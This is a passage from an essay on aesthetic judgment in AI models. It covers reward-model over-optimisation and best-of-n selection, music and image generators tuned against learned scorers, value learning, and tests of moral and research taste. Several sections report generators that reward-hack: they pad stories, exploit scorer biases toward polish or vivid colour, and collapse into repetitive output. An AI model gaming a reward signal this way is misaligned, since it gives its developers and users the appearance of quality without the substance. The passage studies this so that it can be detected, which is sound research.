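A single internal feature that drives aesthetic verdicts across styles would be strong evidence of understanding. Suppose a researcher studying an audio-language model finds a feature that is active when a composer has prepared a theme's return well. She artificially strengthens it while the model rates 40 chorales and 40 pop songs, and the ratings rise by 0.8 points for the chorales and 0.7 for the pop songs. Strengthening random patterns by the same amount changes the ratings by only 0.1 points. This would suggest that the model wasn't relying on a separate rule of thumb for each style.

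But she would get the same result if the feature responded to clean sound, which also occurs in every style. To rule that out, she would need matched pairs, as in the behavioural tests.

Failing to find a shared feature would prove less, because a model might judge chorales and pop songs by different but equally valid methods. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for the mechanism behind a task and found several, each sufficient on its own and with little overlap between them. Finding a crude shortcut wouldn't prove a lack of understanding either, because shortcuts can work well together. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit.

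As of late 2026, most of the detailed evidence Queloz and Beckmann cite comes from fairly small models and from tasks such as arithmetic and recalling facts. They accept that the leading models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full, but think partial evidence about a particular task can be enough. Some researchers have turned to more practical goals. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's shift towards work it can check on measurable tasks related to the safety of current models.

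Researchers could recognise a sound mechanism for addition because they already knew how addition works. If Sibley was right that nobody can state sufficient conditions for delicacy, they have no such description of delicacy to compare with the mechanism they find in a model that judges vases.

### Grasping the standard and having the experience

Behaviour can show whether a model grasps the standard, much as it does for human critics, though whether the model experiences the work is a separate question. Conclusions about its grasp are never certain and apply only to the kinds of work researchers have tested, but they become more secure as the model succeeds on new works where the known shortcuts fail. Evidence from inside the model can help by revealing shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

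Behaviour can't settle whether a model has aesthetic experiences, at least when it has learned from human writing. If a small child who has never heard anyone talk about being moved by music goes still during a slow movement, her stillness is some evidence that she feels something. A language model has learned from many descriptions of being moved, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. Finding the internal feature behind the model's aesthetic judgment wouldn't settle the question either, because the feature could affect the judgment in the same way with or without any experience.

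## Why the difference matters when machines learn human values

A streaming service that wants to predict which songs people will like doesn't need a model that feels anything when it processes music, and a model that merely imitates human judgment may be good enough. If polished songs are usually better, a model that responds only to polish will sort the catalogue fairly well, and its mistakes will do little harm. Imitation becomes a problem when a developer trains a second system to write songs that the model scores highly. Musicians recorded the songs in the catalogue for their own reasons, and the more polished songs were mostly the better ones. The new system is trained only to raise the score, so it may learn to write songs that are more polished than anything in the catalogue but have no other merit.

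Value learning means having a machine infer what people value from their choices, ratings or words, usually so that it can act on those values. Developers do a version of this when they train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train another model to score well on it. The method is attractive because people can often recognise a moving story or a considerate reply without being able to say what makes it so. But a reward model can predict people's verdicts accurately and still be a bad target for training another model.

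### How selection finds the scorer's mistakes

Suppose a language model writes stories and a scorer rates them by length alone. Of every 100 drafts, 89 are plain 500-word stories, ten are well-developed 800-word stories, and one is padded out to 2,000 words. Readers would give the plain stories 5 out of 10, the well-developed ones 7 and the padded one 3. The scorer gives them 5, 7 and 9 respectively.

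When two random drafts differ in quality, the scorer ranks them as readers do about 90% of the time, because only 1% of drafts are padded. In a method called best-of-n, a developer has the model write n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A padded draft wins whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Drafts to choose from | Chance a padded draft wins | Average length of the winner | Average score | Average quality |
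|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 545 words | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4% | 659 words | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 932 words | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 47% | 1,369 words | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| 256 | 92% | 1,908 words | 8.8 | 3.3 |

With up to 16 drafts, selecting the highest-scoring one helps, because it is usually a well-developed story. With 64, readers would be slightly better off with a random draft, and with 256 they nearly always get padding, even though the score rises throughout the table. The scorer hasn't changed, and its rankings would still match readers' preferences on 90% of random pairs, but selecting from more drafts makes it more likely that the winner is one of the rare drafts it scores too highly.

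This is over-optimisation, pushing a learned score so high that the quality it stood for stops improving or gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of it, and connects it to Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The paper also uses length as an example, reporting that OpenAI's optimised models had sometimes written very long answers where people wanted short ones.

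Random errors do less harm than a misleading cue. If a score equals quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality. The developer gets less quality than the score indicates, but more selection never makes the stories worse. So two judges that are equally accurate on ordinary works can differ greatly as targets, depending on whether their errors are random or follow a cue that a writer can exaggerate.

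### The curve that rises and then falls

Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised texts against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected texts are from what the writing model would produce without selection. For best-of-n, with natural logarithms, it is

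KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance is 0 for a single draft, 0.64 for 4 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, the researchers found that the large model's score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over an unselected text, α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how fast the small model's mistakes take over. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best result would come from choosing among about 150 drafts, and the whole gain would be gone at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the writing model itself, gave a slightly different curve that also rose and fell.

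Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely learned anything. Penalising the writing model for moving far from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and didn't improve the quality achievable at a given distance from that behaviour.

As the researchers acknowledge, the large model was only a stand-in for people. If it also overrated long answers, the study would have counted padding as an improvement.

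A newer analysis asks how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. Moving further than the data supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

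Their proof assumes that knowing the quality of one text doesn't help predict the quality of any other. Understanding should help with such predictions. A critic who grasps why one sonnet is better than another can apply what she has learned to a third, so a judge like her could exceed the limit. Yet when Aouad and colleagues tested real reward models, again with a large model in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This doesn't prove that those reward models generalised as little as the proof assumes, but it gives no sign that they avoided the slow growth.

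### Tuning music to a score

A few researchers have optimised a generator against an aesthetic score and then asked people about the results. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (*SMART*, 2025) tuned a small model that writes piano music to raise its "content enjoyment" score from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on human ratings of ten-second clips. Fourteen listeners then rated unlabelled clips from before and after tuning, and rated the later clips about 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale.

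Some of that gain probably came from repairing faults. The original model sometimes produced very sparse music or even silence, and penalising silence takes little aesthetic judgment. The tuned model wrote more notes, left fewer gaps and varied the loudness more.

The scorer's weaknesses were visible before any tuning. When the researchers played the same ten pieces on five digital pianos, the average enjoyment score ranged from 5.3 to 6.6, although the notes were identical. Silence scored slightly higher for production quality than Ingrid Haebler's recording of a Mozart sonata. After tuning, the model's fragments often outscored recordings by leading pianists, which Jonason and colleagues sensibly treat as a fault in the scorer. When they trained for five times as long and dropped the penalty for moving away from the original model, the scores rose again and the pieces became much more alike.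 The study found that human enjoyment rose with the shorter tuning, but it didn't report listeners' ratings for the longer version, so it doesn't show whether their enjoyment then fell, as expected.

Using several scorers can expose a problem that a single scorer would miss. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned a small music generator to one automatic score at a time and checked it with two others. Each run raised the score it targeted and lowered at least one of the others. For instance, the run that targeted Audiobox Aesthetics raised that score by 0.58 but lowered both the predicted song ratings and a measure of how well the music matched the prompt.

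They also had audio-language models score clips on a written list of seven qualities. One of these judges, Music Flamingo, gave all seven qualities the same score on more than 98% of clips when it rated them together. Tuning a generator to raise these scores improved all seven but lowered all three outside scores. When Music Flamingo rated each quality separately, tuning on its ratings raised all three outside scores.

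Wang and colleagues then played music from their best run to seven new listeners, who preferred it to the untuned generator's music in 36 of 52 comparisons (69%). This result is encouraging but imprecise. Each listener judged many pairs, and an interval that allows for differences between listeners and prompts runs from 48% to 89%. The listeners heard no music from the failed runs, so we don't know whether people would have agreed with the outside scores for those runs.

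Readers also preferred the stories Motwani and colleagues' small model wrote after training on its own comparisons. This result and the piano study suggest that a flawed judge can still improve a generator, at least at first.

### Tuning images to a score

The human evidence for images is on a larger scale. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare the outputs of two unnamed models. When they tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev on the reward model's score alone, the score kept rising, but quality as judged by other AI models levelled off and then fell. Even the best tuned version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator. A second generator, Ideogram 4, won 26.6% when tuned the same way.

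Adding checklists for whether each image followed its prompt helped, but the tuned FLUX still put gibberish text on objects such as napkins and turned storybook illustrations into something like photographs. The researchers therefore had the AI model that marked the checklists also answer written questions about these faults. Rewarding the generator for passing these checks gave it another target to optimize, and it won 52.6% of comparisons. Using the checks only to cancel undeserved reward raised this to 63.5%. The final version scored 69 points higher than the original in Arena's live rating by human visitors, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons between the two.

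Those visitors' votes were new, but they came from the same site as the votes that trained the reward model. If the visitors share an irrelevant preference, images that satisfy it will get higher live ratings too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes one such preference and finds that the bias was weaker in a reward model whose raters' instructions focused less on personal preference. The instructions for another data set told people to click the image they "personally prefer". Asking raters which work they like instead of asking them to judge it, a distinction Hume drew, evidently affects what a reward model learns.

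Reward models can also learn opposite preferences from different collections of human choices. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), the scorer HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed, vivid images, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, simple, muted ones. A model that fills in missing parts of pictures produced unnaturally vivid colours when tuned on HPSv2. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a generator trained with another scorer inserted people into images for no reason and drifted towards animation late in its training. A slight bias towards vivid colour might hardly affect a scorer's accuracy on a random collection of pictures, but it becomes conspicuous when a generator is optimised for that scorer's ratings.

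### Loss of variety

A generator can also fail by producing the same good thing repeatedly. If each work is scored separately, repetition doesn't lower the score. If one kind of song scores 9.0 and every other kind scores 8.9, a system trained only to maximise the score should write the first kind every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this narrowing among the typical failures of optimised image generators.

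*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking in a system that adds chords to a melody while a musician plays. When the system was rewarded for chords that fit the melody, it repeated a few simple ones, which fit well but gave the musician little to respond to. The researchers added a second network that learned to tell the system's chord sequences from real ones, and rewarded the system for fooling that network. They then had 12 expert musicians play with the system. Variety, harmony and speed of adaptation improved, as did the musicians' sense of control.

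The remedy is also a kind of imitation. The second network can discourage repetition by distinguishing repetitive accompaniments from real ones, without any understanding of why repetition is dull. It would presumably also discourage a progression that was better because it was unlike anything in the data.

A listener who compares one pair of clips at a time can't notice that all the winners are alike. Suppose listeners prefer a tuned generator's song to the original's in 70% of single comparisons. After hearing ten songs from each generator, 60% might prefer the original's set, because the tuned songs all have the same chords and the same build to the chorus. Researchers therefore need people to judge sets of works as well as individual ones.

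### Optimisation as a test of judgment

Over-optimisation is a nuisance for developers, but researchers can use it to test a judge. They can let a generator search for works that the judge rates highly, then ask people who were not involved in the training whether those works are good.

Suppose a language model writes 256 stories for each of 100 prompts, and a judge picks its favourite from each of the first 4, 16, 64 and all 256. Readers compare each favourite with a random story from the same prompt, without knowing which is which. With four readers per pair, there are 400 comparisons for each batch size, enough to measure the preference to within about 5 percentage points. If readers prefer the judge's favourites 62% of the time with 4 stories and 72% with 256, the judge is finding something that readers value too. If their preference for another judge's favourites falls from 61% to 38%,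 that judge has been using a cue that stops identifying better stories as the batches get larger.

Unlike a matched pair, this test doesn't require the researcher to guess the cue in advance. Sibley's man without taste might get by for years with his rules about delicate vases, but someone who searched thousands of vases for the one that scored highest under those rules would probably find a clumsy one. Once the search finds misjudged works, the researcher can look for what they have in common and build matched pairs to confirm that it is the cue.

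The readers should include people with relevant expertise and should rate how good the stories are, because a panel that shares the judge's bias toward length will approve of the padding. The experiment also needs a human baseline, because a critic choosing from 256 stories may pick one that suits their own taste but that other critics may not like. If critics' favourites also become less popular as the batch grows, we shouldn't expect a model's choices to keep improving.

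A good result is less conclusive than a bad one, because a weak generator may never write the story that would fool the judge, and a curve that is still rising at 256 may fall at 10,000. A judge whose curve falls may have the right standard but misperceive very strange works, though it is still unsafe to use as a target.

### Why choices alone do not reveal values

Even if the readers do prefer the selected stories, a machine that learns values still has to infer their values from their choices, and in 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. An observer sees only an agent's actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann modelled as the result of two parts: a reward function, which specifies how much the agent values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes.

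A listener who always chooses the louder of two recordings may value loudness, or she may value good playing and mistake loudness for it. She could also, in principle, value quietness but always choose against her own values, or value nothing and choose by habit. Each account predicts the same choices, so the choices alone can't show which one is true, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't tell you what they are.

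Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the accounts agree about what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account doesn't help either. The accounts in which an agent is perfectly rational, perfectly irrational or indifferent to everything are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. A realistic account, with human values and a particular set of human biases, is likely to be more complicated.

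Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake. Hume does this when he excludes prejudiced critics from his true judges, since he assumes that an unprejudiced verdict is a better guide to a work's merit. Matched pairs rely on similar assumptions, because they can show that loudness changes a listener's choice but not that it should be ignored.

The result concerns a learner that assumes only that simpler explanations are more likely, so it is less discouraging than it may sound. People make further assumptions about one another and write many of them down, for example when a reviewer complains that a loud recording has fooled the public. A model trained on human writing has probably learned many of these assumptions. It may have learned that people regard loudness as a distraction, yet it may still give louder songs higher scores, so researchers would need to test what it has learned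 separately from how it scores songs.

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some values have no common scale. A festival director who books an old friend ahead of a better band has expressed a preference, but she may also think that loyalty and merit conflicted and that neither outweighed the other, which a single score would not capture.

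"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social role, rather than match human preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a recommendation service and a competition judge could properly rate the same song differently. A system would still need judgment to apply an agreed standard. If the standard requires a winning song to be "fresh", the system has to recognise freshness in songs nobody has discussed.

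### Moral performance and moral competence

Researchers who test models' moral judgment have begun to distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes this distinction, which is much like the one between imitation and understanding, to Haas and colleagues (2026). They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model reproduces the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other difficulties they raise. Moral verdicts depend on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, so one good answer may not represent a settled view.

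Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining them into a verdict, and noticing when information is missing. They object that many tests use prepared scenarios where the relevant features already stand out. The last of these abilities has a direct counterpart in music, where a competent judge declines to rate a silent file.

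Two later papers reach fairly optimistic conclusions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether eight models still pick out the relevant features of 1,000 moral scenarios when researchers change how the scenarios are presented. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote schemes for marking moral analyses, and these schemes covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people.

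Mentioning a consideration is easier than giving it the right weight, as the photograph critiques showed. Researchers could test this weighting with a moral version of the matched pair. In the first version, a doctor breaks a patient's confidence to warn someone the patient has threatened. In the second, the doctor knows that the threatened person is already safe. The third differs from the first only in the patient's name and city. A competent judge should be more critical of the doctor in the second version but not in the third.

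Optimisation would make this test harder. A language model could write 256 defences of the doctor in the second version. The researcher could then show the judge the defence it finds most persuasive and check whether it approves. Eloquence would be the surface cue in this test. People should read the same defences, since a skilful argument can mislead them too.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions rather than by agreement with people, before anyone decides which moral views a model should hold. This avoids having to choose a panel, but coherence is limited evidence of competence. Some of the judges of creative writing had consistent preferences that often disagreed with the annotators', and a moral judge could likewise be consistent and wrong.

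### Whether art can stand in for morals

Aesthetic judgment has several advantages for practising these tests. Nobody can state sufficient conditions for a vase to be delicate, and the same is probably true for a remark to be tactful. Experts disagree in both areas, though not about everything. A composer can also write many new pieces and change them one bar at a time, while realistic moral cases are difficult to produce and to change one detail at a time.

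Art is a useful test case mainly because the stakes are low. A researcher can push a model that rates music until it fails, and the worst result is some dull songs. Doing the same to a system that allocates hospital beds would be unacceptable. Developers also train models heavily to give acceptable moral answers and presumably put much less effort into aesthetic ones, so a model's judgments about art may reveal more of what it has inferred without direct training.

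But moral claims bind people in a way that aesthetic ones don't. Someone who finds Bruckner dull may be missing something, but she wrongs nobody and needn't change her mind. If she cheats her tenants, we demand that she stop, even if she sees nothing wrong with it. Taste can also vary without anyone being mistaken. Hume accepted that a reader's favourite author may change with age, but we would still think a man's cruelty at twenty was wrong if he had become kind by fifty.

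This difference affects both what a good model should do and who should judge it. A music service should adapt to each listener, but an adviser should not approve of whatever each user already wants to do. Listeners can judge whether they enjoy a song, but the people harmed by a moral decision may not be on the panel that approves it. In that case, high agreement among the raters is poor evidence that they are right.

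Aesthetic and moral judgment also require different abilities, and a model could easily have one without the other. Judging a sonata depends on hearing, while judging a betrayal depends on understanding what people know, intend and owe one another.

A model's failures at judging art are therefore better evidence about its moral judgment than its successes are. If reward models trained on human comparisons repeatedly learn to favour length, polish or vivid colour, we should be suspicious of moral judgments from models trained the same way, because nothing in the method is specific to art. Poor audio processing might explain a failure with music, but not one with short stories. If a model judged sonatas superbly, even under heavy optimisation, we would still have little reason to trust its judgment of betrayals.

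### When outcomes can check taste

Scientists also talk about taste, meaning a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Unlike taste in music, it has consequences that can prove it right or wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used these consequences to compare models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

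The measure of taste was how little computing time a person or model needed to reach a given result. If the best expert on a problem needed 20 hours and a model needed 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best of at least two experts on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It could see its score on one set of data as it worked, but its final score came from a hidden set. This is similar to testing a tuned music generator on new listeners, except that the hidden data had no tastes of their own.

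When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its average score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, but it suggests that part of the model's skill lay in following reliable feedback, which composers rarely get.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also tests research taste, but has no outcomes to score answers against. Models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and are scored by how often they agree with experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 was close to chance, although it had roughly matched the best experts on those four TasteVal problems.

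The two results are compatible. Choosing between proposals differs from designing experiments, and with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. But when a model and the researchers disagree about a proposal, the test can't show which of them is right. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments and proposals with clearly different scores. Carrying out both proposals in a pair would make it possible to check the verdict, at least partly.

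TasteVal covers only part of research taste, because it supplies the problem. *rTaste* (2026) has agents choose what to test after reading a paper, which is closer to what a scientist does. Deciding which questions are worth asking is also the part of research taste that is hardest to check by outcomes, because an experiment can succeed and still interest no one.

In art, the closest thing to an outcome is whether a work continues to be admired. Hume observed that the Homer who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier was still admired in Paris and London. But Cutting's experiments with paintings suggest that works stay admired partly because they are already famous, and developers can't wait centuries to test a model. Moral decisions have outcomes we can observe sooner, such as how many patients a hospital's policy saved. Those figures can correct a mistaken prediction, but someone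 still has to judge whether saving more patients justified deceiving some of them.
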